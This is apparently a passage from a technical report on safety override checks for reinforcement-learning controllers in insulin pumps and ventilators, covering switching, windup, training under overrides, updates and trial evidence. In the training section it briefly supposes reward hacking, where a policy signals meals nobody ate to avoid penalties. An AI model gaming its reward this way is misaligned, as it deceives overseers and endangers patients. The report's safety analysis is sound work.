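If no common function exists, the device can still require a dwell time, a minimum period that each controller stays in charge. Each controller then needs only its own function. In the example, V_A = x² + 20y² falls by at least 20% at every step under A, and V_B = 20x² + y² does the same under B. At (4, 0), however, V_A is 16 and V_B is 320, so switching from A to B multiplies the value by 20. At a 20% reduction per step, offsetting that increase takes 14 steps. Two steps are actually enough, because either controller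 brings the state to zero by then, so a dwell time calculated this way can be far longer than necessary. *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a sharper test for linear controllers and a theorem that some sufficient dwell time always exists if each controller is stable alone.

These results are hard to apply to a neural policy and a human body. Engineers would have to show that V falls in every state the patient might reach, and show it again whenever the network changed. Shorten and colleagues note that even for linear systems, a common function can have an arbitrarily complicated shape, so finding one numerically is not easy.

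Delay makes the search larger. If insulin acts for four hours, V must depend on 48 past doses at five-minute intervals, as well as glucose and undigested food. The patient's changing sensitivity adds more systems to the set, one for each possible response to insulin. The standard numerical method works poorly with a very large number of systems and cannot be applied directly to an infinite family.

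The two controllers may also settle at different glucose levels. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024) describes the usual dwell-time theory as applying to subsystems that share an equilibrium. If the conventional controller settles at 110 mg/dL and the learned policy at 130 mg/dL, there is no single equilibrium from which the Lyapunov function V can measure distance.

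Even a single controller often has no stability analysis. *A backstepping control of artificial pancreas for type 1 diabetes* notes that existing insulin control methods largely lack one. It gives a Lyapunov stability proof for a single controller and tests that controller in simulation.

### Chattering, and when to hand control back

Near a switching boundary, small fluctuations can make a device switch back and forth at every step, which engineers call chattering. Suppose an insulin device uses its backup whenever it predicts that glucose will fall below 70 mg/dL. If sensor noise moves the prediction back and forth between 68 and 72, the pump stops or restarts every five minutes. The body smooths out these interruptions, so the main harms are missed insulin and nuisance alarms. A patient on a ventilator would feel the switching more. If the learned policy sets 14 breaths a minute and the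 backup sets 20, successive breaths could last 4.3 seconds, then 3, then 4.3 again.

The early Simplex designs avoided chattering by leaving the learned controller disabled until a person turned it back on. Phan and colleagues proposed two rules for returning control automatically. The first simulates the learned policy several steps ahead and returns control only if the check would not intervene in that time. They used this rule with a 10-step lookahead for their simulated insulin patient. The second returns control only when the system is some distance from the boundary. At top speed, their rover switched to its backup when the nearest obstacle was less than 0.41 metres away and returned to the learned policy only at 0.81 metres. An insulin device could similarly switch to its backup when the lowest predicted glucose is 70 mg/dL and return to the learned policy at 90 mg/dL. This gap between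 the two thresholds is called hysteresis.

Phan and colleagues stress that the choice of return rule does not affect safety, because the check still tests every learned action. This holds if the model is correct. They also found that performance was not very sensitive to the exact look-ahead or distance.

The simplest rule for returning control to the RL policy is a dwell time, a minimum wait after the backup takes over. Switches to the backup have to happen at once, so the wait applies only to switching back. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) tested an RL policy with a simple path-following controller as the backup in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, using a wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They simulated the backup about 1.19 million times and used its longest recovery, 12.45 seconds, as the dwell time. The robot made a decision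 every 0.05 seconds, so each override blocked the policy for 249 decisions.

In simulation on a track with sharp corners, the trained policy strayed up to 1.375 metres from the path on its own and up to 0.708 metres when combined with the backup. But the combination also lowered average speed from 0.730 to 0.492 metres a second, almost the same as the backup alone (0.490). The long dwell time and cautious switching boundary removed nearly all of the policy's speed advantage. On a gently curving track, where the policy rarely needed correcting, the combination lost no speed.

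With a deliberately under-trained policy, the robot strayed up to 0.936 metres. This was within the limit but exceeded the worst case of 0.681 metres in the researchers' analysis, because the analysis had not covered such sharp turns.

If insulin's effects take four to six hours to fade, a dwell time for insulin would be much longer. A device that overrode the policy at 2 p.m. might not return control to it until 7 p.m., after dinner had begun.

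Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, later replaced the clock with a test of the robot's state. The backup returns control to the learned controller once a Lyapunov function of the tracking error has fallen far enough. They argue that arbitrary switching is then stable and dwell times are unnecessary. But they verified the function only for the backup, and the theorem on arbitrary switching requires it to fall under the learned controller too. After the learned controller resumes, the robot's protection comes from the check on each new action.

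The robot had two backups, one with a larger recoverable region and one chosen for higher speed. Each had passed the same design-time analysis. On the physical robot, with the check looking half a second ahead, the researchers injected faults on circular tracks and got these results:

| Backup on the 2026 robot | Largest deviation | Breaches of the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|
| Larger recoverable region | 0.94 m | 0 in 41 interventions |
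| Higher speed | 0.94 m | 0 in 45 interventions |
| Both, with switching between them | 1.11 m | 3 in 43 interventions |

Each backup kept the robot within its limit on its own, but using the two together led to three breaches. These occurred when the device switched directly to the faster backup during a recovery. Looking three-quarters of a second ahead prevented them. Three breaches are too few to estimate a rate.

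The model's errors mattered even more. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, looking one step ahead kept the robot within its limit in all 4,000 runs, but on the physical robot it allowed deviations of up to 11.44 metres. Varying the hysteresis gap in a more realistic simulation had no consistent effect, so the study gives little guidance on how wide it should be.

The driving results from both studies come from wheeled robots, and the second study used a network trained to imitate a human driver, not an RL policy. These results do not show how well either return rule would work in a medical device. Nesti and colleagues note that engineers must design the switching rule for each use case.

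### Windup and bumpless transfer

A PID controller's running sum of past errors is useful only when its own doses can correct those errors. If it keeps adding to the sum while another controller sets the dose, the sum becomes meaningless, a problem called integrator windup.

The illustrative PID controller from the start of this report has a target of 110 mg/dL and gains of 0.002 on the present error and 0.00002 on the sum of errors. If the learned policy is in charge for four hours while glucose averages 170 mg/dL, the PID controller accumulates 48 errors averaging 60, which sum to 2,880. The policy then brings glucose to 110 and hands over. The present error is zero, but the sum alone makes the controller deliver 0.058 units of insulin every five minutes, or 0.69 units an hour, above the background rate. Unless the sum changes much in the meantime, the controller keeps adding insulin until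 glucose falls to about 81 mg/dL.

*Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes the MiniMed 780G as combining PID with an insulin-on-board feature. This feature would limit the excess insulin but not remove its cause.

MPC can have a related fault. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* describes a controller that estimates the mismatch between its model and the patient. If such a controller had no record of the learned policy's doses, its estimate would treat their effect as a change in the patient, and it might cut insulin long after those doses had worn off.

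To prevent PID windup, designers can stop the sum while another controller is in charge, or reset it at handover:

sum = (dose now being delivered − k_P × error − k_D × change in error) / k_I

The PID formula then starts from the dose the pump is already giving, which avoids a sudden jump in treatment. This is called bumpless transfer. In the example, with glucose steady at 110 and no insulin above the background rate, the formula sets the sum to zero.

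The same formula is dangerous during an emergency takeover. Suppose the check removes the learned policy because it is giving 0.3 units above background every five minutes at a glucose of 110 mg/dL. Bumpless transfer sets the sum to 15,000, so the PID controller keeps giving 0.3 units. At 70 mg/dL it would still be giving about 0.22 units. A protective handover has to change the dose abruptly, so the device should use bumpless transfer only when it returns control under safe conditions.

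Large jumps in dose are likely when one controller hands over to another. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022) compared OpenAPS, an insulin controller that patients use, with the pump algorithm from a six-month clinical trial. Their doses differed when glucose was heading outside 70 to 180 mg/dL or when the controller predicted a high or a low. An override check is most likely to intervene at these times.

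Gradually blending the two controllers' commands would soften the jump. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes varying weights instead of the original Simplex's all-or-nothing switch. Jäger and colleagues (2026) explain why such blends are hard to certify. The commands can cancel out, or the system can settle where neither controller alone would have taken it. To be safe in every state, the blend may also have to bring in the backup earlier than necessary.

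Suppose an insulin device's background rate is 0.8 units an hour, or 0.067 units per reading, and glucose is steady at 85 mg/dL. The learned policy proposes 0.133 units and the backup proposes zero. An equal blend delivers 0.067 units, which is the background rate, so glucose stays at 85 although the backup alone would have raised it.

### Controllers that correct each other's corrections

Two controllers can also conflict when both are in charge of the same measurement all the time. Suppose one part of a ventilator sets the breathing rate and another sets the size of each breath, and both are there to bring carbon dioxide to a target. The measurement arrives one step late. Each part corrects 60% of the error it last received:

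next error = present error − 0.6 × previous error

If carbon dioxide has been 10 mmHg above target, the errors develop as follows:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | 10 | 4 | −2 | −4.4 | −3.2 | −0.6 |
| Both controllers | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 |

One controller acting alone overshoots slightly and then settles, but the controllers together correct 120% of an outdated error, so the swings grow. The shared record used to prevent double dosing helps here only if each controller uses it to subtract corrections that have not yet shown up in the measurement.

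The same risk arises when controllers manage blood pressure after severe bleeding. *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration* describes automatic controllers that raise blood pressure by infusing fluid, and tests others that raise it with drugs that narrow the blood vessels. If both types ran at once without coordination, each would respond to changes caused by the other.

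When two controllers give opposing treatments, a steady glucose reading can hide the conflict. Suppose an insulin controller has a target of 110 mg/dL and a separate glucagon controller has a target of 140. At 125, one gives insulin, the other gives glucagon, and the reading stays flat. If the glucagon runs out with 2 units of insulin on board, that insulin is predicted to lower glucose by 100 mg/dL. Suspending the pump for an hour offsets only 40 of that, so the predicted low is 65 mg/dL.

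### Different sampling periods

Controllers that make decisions at different intervals can accidentally act in a harmful order. In the abstract example, suppose A acts at every step except when B has a new result. If B produces a result every second step, the two alternate and the state grows without limit. If B produces one every third step, A acts twice in a row between B's turns and the state reaches zero.

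A controller that updates slowly also relies on old readings, which has the same effect as a lagging sensor. If a learned policy sets the insulin rate only every 30 minutes and glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, then 25 minutes after an update the rate is still based on a reading that is 50 mg/dL too high.

Some devices change the interval between their decisions. *Performance of a closed-loop glucose control system* reports tests in pigs of an AI-based controller that normally acts every 10 minutes, but every 5 when glucose is low or changing quickly. The researchers reported no errors in integrating the controller with its sensor. A PID controller that changed its interval this way would need different gains for each interval. At an error of 60 mg/dL, the illustrative gain of 0.002 gives 0.12 units per decision, which is 0.72 units an hour at the 10-minute interval and 1.44 at the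 5-minute interval.

### Who is in charge?

A patient or clinician also acts as a controller, and may not know which of the others is active. Suppose someone stops announcing lunch because the learned policy usually detects it. If the device has switched to a backup that cannot detect meals, a 60-gram lunch gets none of the 6 units of insulin it needs up front. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the policy has already given 4 units for the meal and the person, believing that the backup is in charge, injects the full 6 with a pen, the extra 4 units are enough to lower glucose by 200 mg/dL.

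On a ventilator, a clinician might raise the breathing rate by hand while a learned policy controls the size of each breath. The policy may respond with smaller breaths, offsetting the effect of the higher rate. The clinician, seeing no improvement, may then raise the rate again.

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers the design, testing and labelling of such automatic devices. According to the consultancy RegDesk, it uses "automation bias" for users' tendency to believe automated information without verifying it, and "complacency" for monitoring a device less closely because they trust it. It defines fallback mode as the mode a device enters when it stops operating because of a detected fault. An override check may hand over control many times a day without a fault, and a display that reports only faults would not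 show these handovers. Users would soon find it easy to ignore a message at every handover, which is another reason to prevent chattering.

Recall records are unlikely to show how often a learned policy causes such conflicts. Probably no authorised insulin device contains an RL policy, so finding no recalls of those devices that involve RL would not be evidence that the combination is safe.

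## How overriding changes what the policy learns, and what updates do to the guarantee

The safety proof for an override check remains valid only if its assumptions stay true after further learning and software updates. Overriding also complicates learning, because RL links each choice to its result, and after an override the result comes from a dose the policy did not choose.

### The dose in the record

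An RL training program learns from records that each contain a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Suppose the person from the earlier examples has a glucose of 150 mg/dL, 1 unit of insulin on board and a correction factor of 50. Suspending the pump for an hour offsets 40 mg/dL of the fall, so the largest acceptable dose is 1.4 units. The learned policy proposes 6 units, the check cuts the dose to 1.4, and glucose stays in range. If the program records 6 units as the action, the policy learns that 6 units is a good dose in this state, even though it would be enough to lower glucose by 300 mg/dL.

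Such records also don't train the policy to propose smaller amounts. The check cuts proposals of 1.5, 6 and 25 units to 1.4, so all three receive the same reward.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this "naive" recording, but it suits on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which improve a policy using actions that its current version chose, in this case 6 units. The record is also accurate as a description of the policy and the check together, but it becomes dangerous when the check is changed or removed.

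The training program can store other records instead, or restrict what the policy may choose:

| Method | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 6 units | The result of 1.4 units |
| Penalty | 6 units | The result of 1.4 units, minus a penalty |
| Delivered action | 1.4 units | The result of 1.4 units |
| Both | One record of each of the last two kinds | As above |
| Masking | A dose the policy chose from the allowed range | The result of that dose |

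Recording the delivered dose correctly matches the patient's response to the dose the patient received, but the policy learns nothing about the effect of the 6 units it proposed. On-policy algorithms also learn poorly from these records, because a policy that usually proposes about 6 units would hardly ever have chosen the 1.4 units delivered. Off-policy algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose. If the check suspends the pump instead of trimming the dose, many of the recorded doses are zero, and the policy learns to imitate the backup.

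The policy learns from a penalty where the check's boundary lies, but if the penalty is too large, the policy may give too little insulin, since a policy that never doses never triggers a check against low glucose. Krasowski and colleagues also warn of reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. If the same policy supplies the meal detection that the check relies on, it could avoid penalties by signalling meals that nobody has eaten.

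Projection moves a proposal to the nearest allowed dose, so every excessive proposal becomes exactly 1.4 units, and training covers the edge of the allowed range far more than the middle. A dose at the edge also uses up the whole allowance. After 1.4 units the predicted low, even with the pump suspended for an hour, is 150 − 50 × 2.4 + 40 = 70 mg/dL, and the next limit is zero. Krasowski and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row left very little room for the next action. Replacing a refused dose with a random allowed one avoids this concentration of doses at the edge.

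Masking removes the mismatch, since the policy can only choose allowed doses. If the doses form a continuous range, one way to do this is to rescale the policy's output:

delivered dose = output × (largest allowed dose / largest possible output)

If the policy's outputs run from 0 to 10 and the dose limit is 1.4 units, an output of 6 gives 0.84 units. The same output gives a different dose whenever the limit changes, which makes the policy harder to learn. The version Krasowski and colleagues tested also requires the allowed range to have the same centre as the full range. Insulin doses do not meet this condition, because both ranges start at zero.

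### Training with the check switched on

Keeping the check on during training makes exploration less harmful. It can also speed up learning, because the policy has fewer actions to try. Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone, using five RL algorithms with ten random seeds each. Policies trained with a check never broke the safety limits, and they learned about as fast as policies trained without one, or faster. The unchecked policies still broke the limits after their performance had levelled off.

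On the drone task, penalising overrides produced the highest reward and the fewest overrides. It also beat the average policy trained without a check. Recording the delivered action helped when the check used projection but hurt when it used replacement.

Other work also favours training with the check. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) found in simulations and on a real drone that a policy performs better if it learns to account for the filter that will later correct it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested policies that also choose how long to wait between actions, with longer waits counting as better. Without the check and its penalty, the average wait for a simulated drone fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds, and one measure of how far the drone strayed tripled. The experiment removed both together, so the difference may not be due to the check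 alone.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) claims to prove that filtering need not stop a program from finding the best policy that obeys the safety constraints. That would answer a common objection to training under a filter, but constraints stricter than the patient needs would still reduce the benefit.

The case against training with the check on is that a policy can come to depend on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 policies on a pendulum and on simulated spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups. They then tested every final policy 100 times, with the check on and with it off.

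These are the results for PPO in two-dimensional docking, where the check enforced speed limits using a safe region defined in advance:

| Training in Hamilton and colleagues | Docked, check on | Docked, check off | Violations per run, check off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, no penalty | 59.6% | 47.4% | 132 |
| No check, penalty for violations | 67.2% | 68.3% | 1.1 |
| Check, no penalty | 85.3% | 83.2% | 155 |
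| Check, penalty for overrides | 88.2% | 89.2% | 1.2 |
| Check, delivered action recorded | 0% | 0% | 18 |

The success rate alone would suggest that training with a check and no penalty worked well. But with the check off, those policies broke a speed limit on about two-thirds of their steps. The penalty taught the policies to obey the limits, whether or not the check was on during training. (The last row has few violations only because its runs ended after about 18 steps.)

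When a different check simulated the backup controller before accepting each action, docking success depended on having the check on. Policies trained without a penalty docked in 92% of runs with the check on and 34% with it off. Training with a penalty narrowed the gap; the rates were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, policies trained with a penalty did equally well with the check on or off. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that whether a policy comes to depend on the check varies by chance with the random seed, but that training with a check always carries that risk.

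Overall, they found it most effective to train the policy without a safety check and penalise real violations. That is reasonable in a simulator, but each violation in a patient would cause harm.

Recording the delivered action had very different effects in different studies. On Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum, PPO policies trained this way needed 28 interventions in a 200-step run and failed after an average of 65 steps without the check, while SAC policies performed no worse. That fits PPO being on-policy and SAC off-policy, but Phan and colleagues tried one algorithm of each kind on a pendulum mounted on a cart, and both failed. When training replaced unrecoverable actions with the backup's and recorded those, the finished policy took an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. When training penalised the unrecoverable action and ended the run, the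 policy took no unrecoverable actions in 1,000 test runs. The second method changed two things at once, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

The safety proof still holds when a policy depends on the check, because the proof allows for random proposals, but the system loses a layer of protection. In the earlier example of independent failures, a dangerous dose got through once in a million decisions. If training under the check raises dangerous proposals from one in 1,000 to one in ten, a dangerous dose gets through 100 times in a million decisions, even though the check is as good as before.

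### Neural Simplex

Neural Simplex, the design by Phan and colleagues that supplied the earlier definition of a recoverable state, retrains the policy while the device is running. When the policy proposes an unrecoverable action, the backup takes over and the policy continues in "shadow mode", making proposals that the device does not carry out. At each step, the retraining program does the following:

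1. It takes the policy's proposal and adds some random noise.
2. It simulates one step of what would have happened if the device had carried out that proposal.
3. It stores the proposal with the simulated result, and gives it a large negative reward if it was unrecoverable.
4. It updates the policy.

For the patient at 150 mg/dL, the program would therefore store the 6-unit dose with its simulated effect, while the patient received the backup's dose. The program never trains the policy on the backup's doses, because the policy would learn to copy them. Once the look-ahead rule described earlier returns control to the policy, the program stops updating it until the next override.

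The method worked well on a simulated rover. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested each version of the policy without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting points. The number of runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training reduced unrecoverable runs only to 78. The method probably did better because its retraining concentrates on states near the boundary. But progress was uneven. After 20,000 updates, the policy caused fewer overrides than at the start but earned a lower average reward.

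The artificial-pancreas study used a simple linear model of a patient between meals, and the policy set only background insulin. Retraining started from the deliberately under-trained policy mentioned earlier and lasted 10,000 runs with the backup available. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none after that. When tested alone, the original policy had failed in every run, whereas the retrained policy reached an unrecoverable state in none of 1,000 runs.

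Average total reward rose from 824 to 2,402, mostly because the runs lasted longer. The original policy's runs averaged 217 steps and the retrained policy's lasted the full 500, so reward per step rose by only about a quarter. The backup took over in 250 runs, and the design makes at least one update each time that happens, but the paper reports only 61 updates and does not explain the difference.

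The simulated step is the larger problem for a real patient. The controllers in the study could observe the model's full state, including insulin under the skin, and the program could calculate the effect of a dose that was never given. In a real device, that calculation would have to rely on a model of the patient, probably the same one the check uses. If the model assumes a correction factor of 50 when exercise has raised it to 70, the policy learns that 1.4 units is acceptable. Overrides then become rarer because the policy has learned the check's rule, including its error, so a falling override rate is weak evidence that the patient is safer.

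### Learning from a conventional controller's records

Offline RL can train a policy on records from a conventional controller. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) tested this on the 30 virtual patients of the UVA/Padova simulator. A well-tuned PID controller generated 208 days of records for each patient. Random noise was added to the background insulin, and errors to the carbohydrate counts, so that the records covered a wider range of doses. The learned policies then set the background insulin, while a standard formula set the meal doses.

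The main difficulty is that a program can badly overestimate the value of a dose that is not in the records. TD3-BC, the most consistent of the three methods, counters this by keeping the policy's doses close to the recorded ones.

| Results in Emerson and colleagues | In range | Below 70 | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| TD3-BC, learned from PID records | 65.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
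| BCQ, learned from PID records | 65.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| CQL, learned from PID records | 56.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| RL by trial in the simulator | 34.9% | 4.1% | 13.3% |

TD3-BC needed about 100 days of records to improve on the PID controller it had learned from, and Emerson and colleagues note that it received carbohydrate information that the controller did not. The quality of the records also mattered. When the PID controller used its 20th-best settings instead of its best, glucose under the resulting policy spent 13.2 percentage points less time in range and 8.1 points more below it. Time below range was still 4.7 points lower than under the poorly tuned controller, perhaps because those records contained more episodes of low glucose to learn from.

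A good controller's records contain few states where a backup is needed, because the controller mostly keeps patients out of them. If glucose is below 70 mg/dL for 0.4% of the time, 208 days of records contain about 20 hours of low glucose. They may not include 150 mg/dL with 3 units on board, which is safe but unrecoverable in the earlier example. Adding noise to the doses helps, but in a real patient it means deliberately giving the wrong dose.

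The log of a combined device would be even more one-sided. If the check never allows more than 1.4 units in a given state, the log will contain no data on the effect of 2 units there, however many years it covers, and a policy trained on it would have to extrapolate. The log should at least store the proposed dose, the delivered dose and the reason for any difference, so that the two doses are not confused in later training. Emerson and colleagues had a similar problem with missing sensor readings. They filled the gaps with the target glucose value, which the policy could not distinguish from a real reading, and time in range fell by 7.3 points.

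### What survives an update

An update that changes only the policy leaves the core of the safety argument intact, because the proof doesn't depend on what the policy proposes. Hobbs and colleagues count this as a main advantage of override checks. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the guarantee does depend on a correct safety test, sufficient knowledge of the system, and observations within known error bounds. Updating the policy doesn't directly change these conditions, but it can undermine the evidence that they hold.

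| Premise | What survives a policy update | What may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harms are specified correctly | The list of limits | Its completeness, if the new policy causes a harm nobody listed |
| The device knows the patient's state | Error bounds that hold at any glucose level and rate of change | Error rates measured while the old policy kept glucose steady |
| The model covers the body | Worst-case limits on insulin's effect | Error ranges calibrated on the old policy's records |
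| The backup works | A proof for every recoverable state | Tests of only those handovers the old policy caused |
| Switching does no harm | The check on each dose | Dwell times and stability proofs for the old pair of controllers |

These failures happen because a new policy takes the patient to different states. Suppose the check misses 2% of dangerous doses when the patient has more than 3 units of insulin on board and 0.01% otherwise. If only 1% of the old policy's dangerous proposals came with that much insulin on board, testing would find a miss rate of about 3 in 10,000. An updated policy that doses earlier for meals might raise that share to 20%, which would raise the miss rate to about 41 in 10,000 with the same check.

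Running the new policy in shadow mode before giving it control would catch gross errors, such as a proposal of 25 units. But the old policy is still dosing during this test, so the patient reaches only the states that the old policy leads to. What the new policy would propose after its own early meal doses remains untested until it takes over.

Continuous learning also removes the chance to choose a good version of the policy. Emerson and colleagues tested the final version from trial-based RL, because a device that keeps adapting would use its latest version. In their tests, 13.3% of runs failed. Fox and colleagues got their low failure rate only by discarding versions that did badly in validation. A device could do the same by keeping its policy fixed while a candidate trains separately, then installing the candidate only if it passes a set of tests.

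An update to the check is more serious because the proof depends directly on the check. If a clinician changes its correction factor from 70 to 50, the largest dose for the person at 150 mg/dL rises from the 0.94 units calculated earlier to 1.4. A policy that learned to stay within the old limit will keep proposing doses below it. A policy that learned from naive records may still propose 6 units, so the patient's dose immediately rises by half, along with the limit. The check also changes if it retrains its glucose predictor on the policy's data, as the one built by Huang and colleagues could if it kept learning after sale. Each update to the policy would then change the data used to train the predictor.

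Even if both parts are frozen, the guarantee may no longer hold as the patient changes. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the system's response to an action stays the same over time, but insulin sensitivity changes with age, weight and illness. Learning after deployment could track those changes, which is the best reason to allow it. But if each device learns from its own user, the policies will soon differ from user to user, and a trial of the original policy will not have tested any of them.

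## What evidence can show that a combined device is safe

Even if the policy stays fixed, testing it on a few people for a few weeks reveals little about rare harm. Developers can also use proofs, simulations and monitoring after release, but each misses different problems.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about a model | No learned dose can lead to a defined harm, if the assumptions hold | Anything the model leaves out |
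| Simulation | How often the device fails across many virtual patients and faults | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Human trial | Glucose control and common harms in people like the participants | Rare harms, and people the trial excluded |
| Monitoring after release | Rare harms in ordinary use | Harms nobody reports |

### Proof about a model

A proof, such as the induction argument for override checks, covers every dose a learned policy could propose, which no test can do. However, it applies only to the patient its equations describe. In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA recommends that manufacturers who rely on mathematical analysis describe its simplifying assumptions and explain how safety mechanisms and fallback modes would limit harm if those assumptions fail.

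*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that a proof about one component gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system. Progress on this has been slow. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers, mainly with transport in mind, and reported that no method existed for certifying machine-learning systems. The 2026 agenda still lists combining different kinds of evidence as a research challenge.

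### Simulation and its shared omissions

A simulator can produce more patient time than any trial. In *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025) generated 4.5 million days (12,328 years) of data from the 100 virtual patients in the University of Virginia's simulator, varying meals, physical activity, insulin type and insulin sensitivity.

If a device ran for that long without a severe low, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.024 per 100 patient-years. But the true rate has two parts:

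true rate = rate from causes in the simulator + rate from causes it leaves out

More simulated time narrows the estimate of only the first part. If the simulator does not model blocked infusion sets, a million more simulated years would provide no information about them.

The problem is worse when developers train and test a policy on the same simulator. Suppose the simulator's virtual patients absorb 80% of every meal within two hours. Someone whose glucose is 120 mg/dL eats 60 grams of carbohydrate, which will eventually raise it by 300 mg/dL, and the policy immediately gives the 6 units of insulin needed to offset the full rise. If 60% of the insulin has acted after two hours, the simulated glucose is 120 + 240 − 180 = 180 mg/dL. But a real high-fat meal might be only 40% absorbed by then, which would leave the person at 120 + 120 − 180 = 60 mg/dL. The policy learned to dose early because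 its training included no slowly absorbed meals, and the test can't reveal the error because it includes none either.

An MPC controller usually has some protection against this. The Virginia controller plans with a simple linear model of glucose and insulin, and its developers test it on the much more detailed simulator. The test can reveal errors in the simple model that the simulator does not share. According to the FDA guidance, the model used for design will generally differ from the one used for evaluation. A policy trained in the simulator lacks this protection because its design and evaluation models are the same. RL training also reinforces any behaviour that earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that does so only because of the simulator's errors.

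Testing on a second simulator, as suggested for HyCPAP, would restore the separation, especially if a different group had built that simulator from different patient data. The testing would still miss causes of harm that neither simulator includes.

The FDA recommends assessing a simulator's credibility for its "context of use", meaning what the simulator is used to show in the evidence. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly. Validation compares its predictions with data that the modellers did not use to build it. The assessment should also cover how uncertainties in the sensor, pump and patient models combine.

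A combined device's context of use includes the doses that its learned policy proposes. A simulator might predict glucose accurately after the gradual doses of a PID controller but not after 4 units of insulin delivered before the sensor registers a meal. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same point about RL policies in general, and treats a learned policy's distance from past practice as a sign of how much of the treatment remains untested.

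Some faults appear only with real hardware. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the actual pump and controller to a virtual patient. This could reveal a duplicated dose command that a purely virtual test would never produce, although the patient's response would still be simulated.

### What a small trial can show

Severe hypoglycaemia means low glucose that requires help from another person. If these events occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in T patient-years is e^(−rate × T). Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

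upper limit = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

In the first AIDANET bolus trial, the home period with the RL component lasted seven days. Sixteen people using a device for that long contribute 0.31 patient-years. If none of them has a severe event, the true rate could still be as high as 9.8 events per patient-year.

| Use without a severe event | Patient-years | 95% upper limit per patient-year |
|---|---|---|
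| 15 people for 20 hours | 0.034 | 88 |
| 16 people for 7 days | 0.31 | 9.8 |
| 50 people for 4 weeks | 3.8 | 0.78 |
| 300 people for a year | 300 | 0.01 |

The third row is the planned use of AI priming in the larger AIDANET trial. Even if no event occurred, that use could not rule out a rate of 78 per 100 patient-years. Showing a rate below 1 per 100 patient-years takes about 300 patient-years with no events, about 474 with one event, and about 630 with two.

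Studies of automated insulin devices have generally found fewer than about 10 severe events per 100 patient-years, and some trials have recorded none. The rate depends heavily on who takes part and how the researchers define an event. If the usual rate is 5 per 100 patient-years and a new policy doubles it, a randomised trial would need about 490 patient-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the usual rate is 1 per 100, the trial would need about 2,450 in each group.

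The number of people in a trial matters as well as the total time they are followed. Suppose a policy is dangerous for one user in 100, perhaps because that person is unusually sensitive to insulin. A trial of 16 people has an 85% chance of including nobody like that. A trial that followed 30 people for ten years would collect 300 patient-years of data but would still have a 74% chance of including nobody like that. A trial needs 299 participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one such person.

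A small trial can estimate time in range much better than severe events, because each participant supplies a glucose reading every five minutes. It can also expose gross errors and usability problems. It is a reasonable step before a larger trial, provided no one treats two weeks without a severe event as proof of safety.

### A neural network that copies a controller

UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* describes a trial in which a neural network dosed insulin in 15 adults. The network was trained to reproduce the university's MPC controller, and each participant spent 20 hours in a hotel with each system, in random order. Glucose was in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with MPC. It was below 70 mg/dL 2.0% of the time with the network and 1.8% with MPC. The network reduced the computing load sixfold, which matters for a small pump.

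To train such a network, Castillo and colleagues treated the MPC controller as a fixed function. Given a state x, it always returns the same dose, MPC(x). The training program adjusts the network to minimise the average of

[network(x) − MPC(x)]²

Raw simulation data contain far more ordinary states than rare ones, so a network trained on them can be accurate on average but poor in an emergency. The researchers therefore kept a new example only if it differed enough from its nearest stored neighbour:

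(x − x′)ᵀ Sₓ (x − x′) + S_u (u − u′)² > J*

Here x and u are the new state and its dose, x′ and u′ are the neighbour's state and dose, and J* is the minimum difference. The matrix Sₓ weights differences between states. The number S_u weights differences between doses, so a larger S_u keeps more examples where a small change in the patient's state changes the dose sharply.

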